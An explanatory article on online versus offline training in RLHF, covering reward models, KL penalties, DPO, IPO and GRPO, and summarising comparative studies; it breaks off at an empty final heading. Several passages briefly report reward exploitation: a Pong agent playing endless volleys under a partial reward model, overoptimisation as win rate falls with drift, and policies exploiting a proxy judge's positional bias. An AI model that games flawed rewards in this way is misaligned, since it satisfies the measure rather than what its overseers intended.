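# Online and offline training in reinforcement learning from human feedback: KL drift, reward exploitation and collapse

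## What do online and offline mean in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for tasks such as summaries, advice and conversation, where nobody can write a rule for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. It became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as one part of the training that follows pretraining on text.

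Researchers classify RLHF methods as online or offline. Roughly, offline methods use a fixed collection of judgements, while online methods collect new data as the model changes. In some papers the new data is only the model's answers, and in others it also includes human judgements, so two papers can use the same word for different procedures.

### From preference pairs to a policy

The usual pipeline starts from a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Thousands of these choices make a dataset of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people were far more consistent when comparing two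 clips of an agent's behaviour than when scoring one.

To turn choices into numbers, RLHF borrows a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that only the difference in reward affects the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If two responses have rewards 1 and 0, people should pick the one with the higher reward about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so the scale has no natural zero. Chess ratings work similarly, with a gap in points corresponding to a probability of winning.

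A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Developers train it to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the dataset, where x is the prompt. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

The model under training is the policy. Its probability of giving response y to prompt x is π(y | x). A frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model π_ref, marks the starting point. The policy should then maximise

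E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree, its unit is the nat, and β sets the price of each nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from narrowing to a few high-scoring answers.

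This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π_opt multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. It is optimal because the objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π = π_opt.

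Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The multipliers are exp(2), about 7.39, and exp(0), which is 1. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, with a KL of about 0.33 nats. The objective is then 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.72. It would be 0.5 if the model stayed at the reference, and about 0.65 if it always gave the better response, because the KL would then be 0.69 nats. The optimum therefore keeps some probability on the worse response. A smaller β would reduce that probability.

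The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the training responses or when they were judged, but both matter in practice because nobody can apply the formula directly. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so training has to approach the optimum through samples. The learned reward is also trustworthy only near the responses that people have compared. Even when the reward is known exactly, training can be slow to approach the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a sentiment classifier in place of people, which made it possible to estimate the optimal policy by sampling. After two million sampled continuations, the trained policy was still well short of that optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

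### Updating the policy

REINFORCE is the simplest way to climb towards the optimum. The policy generates a response, something scores it, and the training program changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient term is the direction that makes this response more likely. R is the reward, usually after subtracting β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) for the KL penalty, and b is the baseline. The update makes a response more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b.

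Suppose again that the rewards are 1 and 0, and leave the penalty aside. With a baseline of 0, sampling the better response raises its probability and sampling the worse one does nothing. With a baseline of 0.5, sampling the better response pushes its probability up, and sampling the worse one pushes its probability down equally hard. With a baseline of 1, only sampling the worse response has an effect, which is to lower its probability. All three baselines give the same expected gradient, because a policy's probabilities sum to one and so the average of ∇ log π over its own responses is zero. A good baseline therefore reduces the noise without changing the average direction. This holds only if the responses come from the current policy and the baseline does not depend on the response it is applied to. If the responses come from another model, the choice of baseline can change the result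 of training.

Two refinements of REINFORCE come up throughout this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) removes the incentive to shift any sampled token's probability beyond a set limit on a single batch, and usually trains an extra network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the limit but drops the network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

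Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues read the exact solution backwards: if the optimal policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the optimal policy. Write h(y) for log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the amount by which training has raised or lowered the log-probability of a response. The reward is then β h(y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when Bradley and Terry's formula takes the difference between two responses. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

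DPO loss = −log σ(β h(y_w) − β h(y_l))

In the example above, the optimal policy has h values of about 0.57 and −1.43. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by β gives 1, the gap between the rewards. Only this gap enters the loss, so the loss does not determine the individual h values. As Lambert notes, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, and some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to responses that are not in the dataset.

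In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out that standard RLHF rests on two approximations: that a score for each response can replace choices between pairs, and that the reward model will generalise to responses unlike those it was trained on. DPO avoids the second but keeps the first, which can cause trouble when annotators agree. If everyone picks the same response from a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens, whatever the value of β, so training pushes the policy towards always choosing that response over the other.

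Their alternative, identity policy optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, minus τ times the KL divergence. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the corresponding loss for a dataset of pairs:

IPO loss = (h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

The gap now has a target value, so with τ at 0.5 and unanimous annotators, training in the two-response example stops when the preferred answer has a probability of about 0.73, whereas DPO would keep raising it towards 1.

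### Who wrote the responses, and when did people judge them?

Developers can run losses such as DPO and IPO offline, on a fixed dataset, or online, on pairs of responses that the policy has just generated. A description of a training loop has to include both what generated the responses that the policy learns from and when people supplied the labels behind the training signal.

Reinforcement learning has a separate pair of terms for the source of the responses. Learning is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from another model or an older version of the policy. The model that produced them is called the behaviour policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this distinction from the offline/online one, which in the wider reinforcement learning literature usually concerns whether training uses a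 fixed dataset or keeps interacting with its environment. In RLHF, that interaction can mean drawing new responses from the policy or asking people new questions, and "online" covers both.

Four combinations matter here.

| Loop | Responses the policy learns from | When people label | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline preference training | A fixed set of pairs | Before training | None in ordinary DPO |
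| Online training with a fixed reward model | Fresh ones from the current policy | Before training | Trained once, then frozen |
| Iterated RLHF | Fresh ones from the current policy | In rounds, on the latest policy's responses | Retrained each round |
| Fully online RLHF | Fresh ones from the current policy | Throughout training | Updated after every small batch |

The boundary between online and offline training is blurry. In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates the response pairs, so the data are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the policy changes. In practice, Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets, often generated by other models. These responses can be very different from the policy's own. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen responses came from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and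 the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Online training is rarely fully on-policy either. PPO implementations commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the responses come from a slightly older policy.

The loop that causes most confusion is online training with a fixed reward model. Its responses are new and its human labels are old. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call this loop online. They apply the IPO loss in both arms of their comparison. The offline arm trains on a fixed dataset, while in the online arm the policy generates pairs and a frozen preference model picks the winners. That preference model learned from the same dataset, so the online arm receives no additional human information. This makes the better results they report for online training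 more surprising than they would be in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an online learner can observe the true reward. (Their paper prints the margin in the IPO loss as β/2 while describing a larger β as stronger regularisation, a description that fits 1/(2β).)

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls nearly the same loop offline. Its offline baseline collects all choices on responses from the SFT model, fits a reward model to them and freezes it, then trains the policy on pairs sampled from the current policy. The update rule differs from that of Tang and colleagues, but in both cases the current policy writes the responses and all the labels date from before policy training. Asghari and colleagues reserve "online" for a loop in which new choices, from a simulator standing in for people, update both models after every batch of 64 prompts. The advantage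 they report over "offline RLHF" is therefore over training with a frozen reward model, not over DPO on a fixed dataset. Both teams work at Google DeepMind, so the terms differ even within one company.

### The comparisons of 2017 and 2019

The older usage of "online" in this line of work refers to the labels. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agent acted, annotators compared clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model learned from the comparisons, all at the same time. To test whether the timing of the comparisons mattered, they also ran a version that collected them only at the beginning of training. The agent in that version kept learning from new experience, but its reward model received no new labels. In these tests, a program that could read the true score supplied the labels instead of annotators, 700 for each robot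 task and 5,500 for each game.

The version trained only on early labels did poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour shifts during training, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce strange behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. They concluded that people should generally give feedback throughout training instead of only at the start. This case is extreme, though, because their agents began as untrained networks and the first clips would have shown little competent play. An SFT language model starts much closer to the behaviour people want.

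Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline training using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and paid human annotators. Both arms used PPO, so the policy learned from its own fresh responses in each. In the offline arm, annotators judged only responses from the original model. In the online arm, they kept judging the current policy's responses during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 more times.

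The results depended on the task. In continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, a model trained on 5,000 labels collected offline did about as well as one trained on 5,000 collected online. Annotators split 50–50 on the cheerful continuations and 52–48 in favour of the online model on the descriptive ones. In summarisation, with 60,000 labels collected each way, annotators preferred the online model's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the table of results, though the paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%. Ziegler and colleagues also found that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

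A lead of 64 to 36 over about a thousand posts is too large to be explained by which posts were sampled, but it could still reflect variation between training runs, which were expensive to repeat with human annotators. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the online model's lead on ROUGE, an automatic score for overlap with a reference summary, may be largely noise. In their results on the Reddit posts, the online model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Since doubling the labels can appear to make a model worse, a single comparison between online and offline labelling is at most suggestive.

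Collecting fresh labels also did not correct the annotators' habits. The online models copied whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, yet annotators preferred their summaries to human-written ones by wide margins. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. They add that the online set-up made quality control harder, which helped the problem go unnoticed.

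For later work they recommended a middle course they called batched data collection, listed in the table as iterated RLHF. Developers label a batch of responses from the original model, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and then collect the next batch from the new policy. Their reasons were mostly practical. When everything ran at once, a bug in one component broke the whole training process, and by the time the monitors identified a careless annotator, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

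## Does online training do better when the preference data are the same?

Ziegler and colleagues changed when the labels were collected, with people judging the newest responses in the online arm. A narrower comparison keeps the human labels fixed. Developers either train the policy directly on a set of preference pairs or use the same pairs to train a reward model that scores new responses. In most published comparisons, using a reward model gives the better policy, often by a wide margin, although weak starting models and weak reward models can reverse the result.

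### A controlled comparison on small models

Tang and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 on T5, a family of language models now considered small and old. They used four public datasets of human preferences: one on summaries of Reddit posts, two from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness, and one of votes from Chat Arena, a website where people compare chatbots side by side.

A model stood in for the human judges. The team trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human choices and used it to relabel all the pairs. From then on its verdicts counted as the truth, so this was the gold preference model. Both arms trained a 770-million-parameter policy with the IPO loss. The offline arm used the relabelled pairs directly. In the online arm, a proxy preference model of the same size learned from those pairs and then judged the policy's fresh responses. (The proxy tended to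 favour a response because of its position in the pair, and online training easily exploited this, so the team had it judge each pair in both orders.)

Online and offline training started from the same SFT model, which had learned to imitate all the responses in the four datasets, both preferred and rejected. The model's responses therefore resembled the fixed data. This favoured offline training, because the fixed data were nearly on-policy at the start.

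Tang and colleagues used the gold model to compare each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online against the gold model itself. They plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model to show how much each arm improved for the same amount of drift. The prompts came from the training data, so the results do not show how well either arm does on new prompts.

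With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, a pattern called overoptimisation. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally had the higher win rate at equal KL. Its lead at the peak was large on summarisation and helpfulness and smaller on harmlessness and Chat Arena.

The online runs all used one configuration, while for the offline runs the team varied the learning rate, regularisation strength and number of steps, and pooled the results. The offline curve therefore shows the best result that any setting achieved at each KL, which should favour offline training. The online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarisation task, but nobody had tuned it for helpfulness, where online training also had a large lead.

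### Why the same labels should give the same policy

The online arm's lead is surprising because its proxy learned only from the fixed pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use information theory to argue that passing the labels through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any, and that sampling from the policy cannot add any either.

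They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the two routes end at the same policy. The reason follows from the algebra behind DPO. Suppose the reward model can express exactly the rewards that a policy can express, namely those of the form β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Fitting such a reward to the pairs is then the same problem as minimising the DPO loss. Call the resulting policy π_fit. Online training now looks for the policy π that maximises

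E[β log(π_fit(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β KL(π ‖ π_fit)

The reference terms cancel, and the right-hand side is highest when π equals π_fit. Online training therefore returns to the policy that DPO found. If DPO gave two responses probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, online training against the rewards implied by that policy would give them the same probabilities. This holds for any number of pairs, however well they cover the possible responses.

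The proof assumes that optimisation is perfect and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. Neither assumption holds in practice. Any performance gap between online and offline training must come from one of these failures, so researchers have tried to find out which.

### Tests of the possible explanations

Online training produces many different responses because the policy changes over time, but this variety explained little of its advantage in an experiment by Tang and colleagues. They saved all the pairs from an online run, along with the proxy's labels, and used them to train a model offline. With the pairs in their original order, the offline run reproduced the online run apart from small numerical differences, as expected, because the starting model, data and loss were identical. When they shuffled the pairs, the offline run did little better than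 ordinary offline training.

Chat Arena was probably an exception, because the shuffled data brought offline training much closer to the online result there. On the other datasets, varied data alone was not enough to close the gap. The order of the data also mattered, presumably because a comparison is most useful while the policy is still likely to give responses like the ones compared. Performance held steady when the team shuffled the data a little, but dropped when they shuffled it more thoroughly.

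Shuffling also moves some of the poor responses from early in the run to the end of training. To test whether offline training only needs better responses, the team sampled both responses in every pair from the final policies of the online runs, which had high win rates, and had the gold model choose the winners. This dataset had stronger responses than the original and more reliable labels than those used in the online runs. Offline training on it still improved only slightly on the SFT model.

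That result conflicts with the theory behind IPO, which describes the optimal policy as an improvement on the behaviour policy, so an excellent behaviour policy should produce an excellent trained policy. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the behaviour policy gives every possible response some probability, while a real dataset contains only a few responses. A model may learn little from a comparison between two excellent answers if it would give neither of them.

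Other datasets gave similar results. One paired responses from step 800 of online training with responses from the final policy, at step 4,000. The paired responses differed clearly in quality, but offline training gained little from them. It did better when each pair had one response from the SFT model and one from the step-800 policy. The original pairs, in which both responses resembled the SFT model's, were also hard to improve on. For offline training, closeness to the starting policy mattered more than high quality or a sharp contrast between the responses.

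Another possibility is that the proxy identifies the preferred response more accurately than the offline policy does. Any policy trained with DPO or IPO can be used to choose between two responses, by picking the one whose probability training has raised more relative to the SFT model. The proxies reached 70–90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at around 70%. The proxies were also more accurate on responses from the online run, although their accuracy declined as the policy moved away from the original data.

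A policy's accuracy as a judge does not by itself explain how well it writes. Among the offline policies, this accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote better responses even though they scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing on the fixed pairs. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the changing training data, since a policy's own responses change as soon as it gets better at separating one batch of pairs, which makes the next batch different. None of the policies could judge their own responses significantly better than chance, although a theoretically optimal policy would do this well.

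The team also found that the probability of the chosen responses in the original dataset fell in every arm. It fell furthest in offline training, which often lowered the probability of both responses in a pair, as DPO does. Offline training can still improve the policy this way, but only indirectly. Online training uses only responses that the current policy generates, and it moves probability between them.

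If this contrast between two responses caused the problem, a simpler loss should remove it. The team tried one called Best-of-2, which trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. On Chat Arena, the gap between online and offline training disappeared, and offline training came out slightly ahead at high KL. The gap remained on the other two datasets. But the shuffled online data now worked about as well as true online training, so with this loss a wider range of responses could account for most of the lead. The explanation may therefore depend on the loss, and the finding about order applies mainly to contrastive losses such as IPO.

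Finally, the team enlarged the policy to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy. Larger policies reached higher peaks at a similar KL. As the policies grew, offline training slowly caught up with online training at the same size. Training on the shuffled data caught up faster on two of three datasets. These trends are rough because the larger models trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps to save computation. They give no reason to expect scale alone to close the gap.

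### Is a good summary easier to recognise than to write?

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling is fundamental. Swamy and colleagues found this unsatisfying because it does not explain the mechanism. They ran their own comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, using models from the open Pythia series, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Their design removes several differences between the arms. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same pairs, and had one extra layer to output a score. Both arms used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of gradient steps. In the online arm, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a training pair. Although this was a single round of fresh sampling rather than a continuous loop, the online arm beat offline DPO by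 10–12 percentage points in win rate. The gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used less preference data.

In a second and perhaps more telling comparison, the researchers took a policy that had already finished offline DPO, sampled new summaries from it, and ranked them with the reward model. Another round of DPO on these summaries produced a policy that was better than both the starting policy and one that had spent the extra steps on a second pass through the original pairs. The reward model evidently still provided useful information that the policy had not learned from direct training on the same pairs.

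Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this. To check whether redundant examples make optimisation easier, they nearly tripled the number of online pairs by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate barely changed. They also tested whether reward models benefit from data collected from many different models, using a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO, as expected, since both were learning from the SFT model's own summaries and differed only in the source of the labels. But a round of online DPO on top of the offline policy still helped.

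Coverage, the extent to which the sampled responses represent those the best policy would give, may also explain why online training does better. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also found in its experiments that on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes, because offline losses control the distance from the reference model less effectively than online ones. They doubt that it fully explains the gap, which remained when they used the same regulariser for online and offline training.

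Their preferred explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model only has to learn what separates good summaries from bad ones, whereas a policy has to learn which token should come next at every point. If the rule for judging summaries is simple, a limited dataset may be enough to learn it, and online training can then search for a policy that satisfies it. Offline DPO has the harder task of learning the policy directly from the same limited data. As evidence, they found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out choices more accurately than the rewards implied by a policy did. They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as larger ones at picking the best of several summaries.

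If this explanation is correct, online training should lose its advantage where judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, which require little planning, and online training added about one percentage point. They also rewarded overlap with a human-written reference summary, as measured by ROUGE-L. A model would need to know the reference to judge by that standard, and if it knew the reference, it could write it out. Online training brought no improvement on this task. A further pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached its maximum score.

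These tests changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries also leave less room for one policy to outperform another, and GPT-4o supplied all the preferences for them. The explanation also does not easily account for the results on shuffled data in the earlier study. The proxy had labelled those pairs, so an offline run on them also learned from the simpler judge, yet it still did poorly on most datasets. A plausible reading of both studies is that online training needs a judge that generalises better than the policy does, and that the policy learns most from this judge on responses close to its own.

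### How often should the policy supply new responses?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the model that generates the training responses has to match the current policy. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on responses from a separate copy of the model. They updated this copy to match the policy after every step in online DPO, at longer fixed intervals in what they call semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO, where all responses came from the starting model.

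For instruction following, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. A fixed reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair. All arms used the same reward model, so the differences between them cannot be due to a better reward model for online training. Others had trained that reward model, so the experiment does not compare online and offline training starting from the same human preference data. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers and no human preferences were involved.

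| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 100 steps | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO, updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
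| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test how well a model follows instructions, with another language model judging the responses. The judge here is GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for response length. Math500 scores are the percentage of correct answers.

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. In mathematics it led by 5 points, even with the sampling model updated only every 100 steps. In instruction following, updating every 100 steps made training too unstable, but updating every 5 or 10 steps worked.

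The amount of data may explain part of this difference. The instruction-following runs had 1,000 prompts and used 32 per step, so 100 steps went through the prompts about three times with an outdated sampling model. The mathematics runs had more than 260,000 problems, and 100 steps covered only a small fraction of them. The number of times the policy revisits the same prompts may therefore matter as well as the number of steps.

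Semi-online and online training performed similarly in most of the results from Lanchantin and colleagues, as they report, but not in all of them. On Arena-Hard, semi-online training with updates every 10 steps scored 43.0, against 50.4 for online DPO, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. It kept less than half of the online lead over offline DPO, whereas training with updates every 5 steps kept almost all of it. The broader finding that responses can be somewhat out of date without much harm agrees with the partial shuffling results from Tang and colleagues, though how far out of date they can be depends on the task.

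Many comparisons of online and offline methods set PPO against offline DPO, which changes both the loss and the source of the responses, a problem Swamy and colleagues raise about a 2024 comparison by Xu and colleagues. The GRPO row helps separate the two effects. GRPO is closely related to PPO, and here it performed about as well as online DPO, slightly worse on some measures and better on one. Both did much better than offline DPO. In this experiment, at least, the source of the responses made more difference than the choice between the GRPO and DPO losses.

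### Weak models and weak judges

Online training depends on whether the policy can produce responses worth learning from. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of different strength: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SFT version of Zephyr-7B, and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). One arm trained each model with DPO on fixed responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback, and the other on responses the model had just generated. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets of responses.

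After one round, Llama's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 24.6 to 34.0 when it trained on its own fresh responses, but only to 27.7 when it trained on fixed ones. Zephyr gained more from fixed responses, which raised its score from 8.1 to 20.8, than from its own responses, which raised it to 13.7. For Phi-2, fixed responses made almost no difference, and its own responses lowered the score from 5.8 to 4.2.

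After a first round on the fixed pairs, Zephyr reached 33.3 with a second round on its own responses, compared with 23.8 with a second round on fixed pairs. Sun and colleagues infer that training has an early stage, in which a model needs diverse responses, and a later stage, in which it needs high-quality ones. They suggest estimating which stage a model has reached before choosing its data.

A simpler interpretation is that the fixed arm contained information that the fresh arm lacked. The responses in UltraFeedback come from many models, some much stronger than Zephyr or Phi-2, so training on them exposes a weak model to answers it would rarely produce itself. In the study by Tang and colleagues, supervised training had already exposed the policy to the dataset's responses before the comparison began, so the results for Zephyr do not contradict theirs. The Zephyr results suggest that a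 developer with a weak starting model should train it on good responses from other sources before training it on its own.

The problem can instead be the judge that labels the responses. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model with half a billion parameters on part of a human-labelled dataset, then used that model to label data for larger models. Their method multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the small model's confidence in its choice, so pairs with low confidence have little effect on training. The method worked well offline. In one online experiment, Qwen2.5-3B generated new responses and the small model labelled them during training.

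The online version did worse. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a separate reward model scored the online policy's response above the SFT model's 55.1% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the offline policy. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 46.2% online and 56.6% offline, so the online policy had become worse than the model it started from. The true gap may be larger, because these offline figures match those reported elsewhere in the paper for a different model, OPT-13B. The corresponding figures there for Qwen2.5-3B are 73.3% and 62.7%.

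Afzali and colleagues attribute the poor results to keeping the annotator fixed while the policy changed. The annotator, a small model, had been trained on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs, and the policy's new responses looked different from those pairs. They recommend updating the annotator continuously but did not test this. Online DPO with a separate reward model, also of about half a billion parameters, reached 85.3% and 66.9%, although they do not describe updating that model either. A frozen reward model can therefore work well in the same loop. The weak annotator may have failed because it became outdated, because it was less accurate or less broadly trained from the start, or both. Confidence weighting was not the cause, since unweighted online training with the same annotator gave similarly poor results.

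This case shows a limit to the advantage of online training. Sampling fresh responses moves the policy toward kinds of responses that the judge has seen few examples of. The policy improves if the judge still ranks them correctly, but otherwise online training keeps giving it wrong labels, whereas offline training at least stays with pairs similar to those the judge learned from.

### Does the comparison ignore the cost?

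Online training uses more computation for the same number of updates because the policy has to generate new responses, which is slow for a large model, and another model has to score them. Tang and colleagues say they did not treat compute as a main factor. Swamy and colleagues matched the number of gradient steps, but their online arm also had to generate and rank 25 summaries for every prompt. Comparing methods at equal KL or equal gradient steps is reasonable, but neither comparison shows which method gives more improvement for the same money.

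Longer offline training does not seem to substitute for online training. Some offline runs by Tang and colleagues lasted 20,000 steps, five times as long as the online runs, and still did not reach the online peak. In the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, the second pass of offline DPO also helped less than a round of fresh samples. But a developer could use the resources saved by training offline for other improvements, such as a larger policy or more human labels, and these comparisons do not evaluate those alternatives.

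The cost of online training also depends on whether a person or a reward model judges the responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that frequent calls to either can make online methods considerably more expensive. Its compromise is to generate one batch of responses with the current model before training and mix them with existing pairs. Semi-online training also reduces the cost, because the sampling model can generate many responses in parallel between updates.

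Online training can cost much more for agents that use outside services. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web. When they tried online GRPO, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20–30 minutes. Their final model used only offline training and scored 26.6 on a Chinese web-research benchmark. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained partly online scored 25.5, but an online-trained agent with 8 billion parameters scored 31.8. These results show that offline training can be good enough for some purposes, but they don't show which method makes better use of a given dataset, because the agents learned from different data.

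In a protein structure prediction experiment, *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) gave online and offline DPO the same number of evaluations of candidate structures. At 100 evaluations, there was almost no difference. At 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every number of evaluations tested. The experiment used only one protein, and each new evaluation gave online DPO new information, which a frozen reward model cannot do. Still, the results suggest that online training may not be worth the extra effort until there are enough evaluations for the policy to change and then learn from how its new outputs are scored.

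Unequal tuning is a less serious objection than cost. The sweep in the 2024 study favoured offline training, and Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results. The evidence from Lanchantin and colleagues is weaker on this point because they gave all the DPO arms within each task the same learning rate and regularisation strength, and offline DPO might have done better with its own. In mathematics, they also let the reference model follow the policy in the online and semi-online arms but kept it fixed offline, which gave the online policies more freedom to change. But the reference model stayed fixed in all the arms for instruction following, where online training had its largest lead.

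## What do fresh responses add, according to theory?

Formal theory supports two explanations for why online training outperforms offline training. An improved policy may produce responses that are more informative to compare, and judging responses may be easier to learn from limited data than writing them.

### Coverage

Coverage, or how well the samples represent the optimal policy's responses, can be poor even in a large dataset. Suppose a prompt has one excellent response, A, which the reference model gives once in a thousand samples, and many ordinary responses of equal quality. People prefer A to an ordinary response 73% of the time, so its reward is higher by 1. With β at 0.145, the optimal policy would give A about half the time.

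If people judge 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference model, only about two of the pairs will set A against an ordinary response, and there is a 14% chance that none will. If exactly two do, there is a 47% chance that people reject A at least once. The other pairs contain no information about A. A policy that gives A 5% of the time would produce about 95 useful pairs per thousand, enough to estimate the 73% to within roughly five percentage points. A policy that gives A 50% of the time would produce about 500.

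In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues measure coverage by describing each response with a list of features and comparing how much those features vary under different policies. The coverage constant C is the smallest number such that, for every weighted combination of features, the variance under the target policy is at most C times the variance under the sampling policy. A large C means poor coverage. The example needs only one feature, which is 1 for response A and 0 for any other response. Its variance is 0.25 under the target policy and about 0.001 under the reference model, so C is about 250 for the reference model. For the policy that gives A 5% of the time, C is about 5.

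Offline training also needs coverage of bad responses. Swamy and colleagues summarise a 2024 proof by Song and colleagues that losses such as DPO need data covering everything the policy might generate, whereas online RLHF needs coverage only near the reference model. This is because online RLHF's KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses. Suppose a dataset contains two responses to a prompt but not a third, bad one. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two, so it is the same whether the policy gives the bad response 1% or 90% of the time. If the reference model gives it 1% of the time, a policy that gives it 90% of the time has a KL divergence of at least 3.8 nats from the reference model. Online training would sample the bad response and penalise the policy for it.

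### How each update improves the next samples

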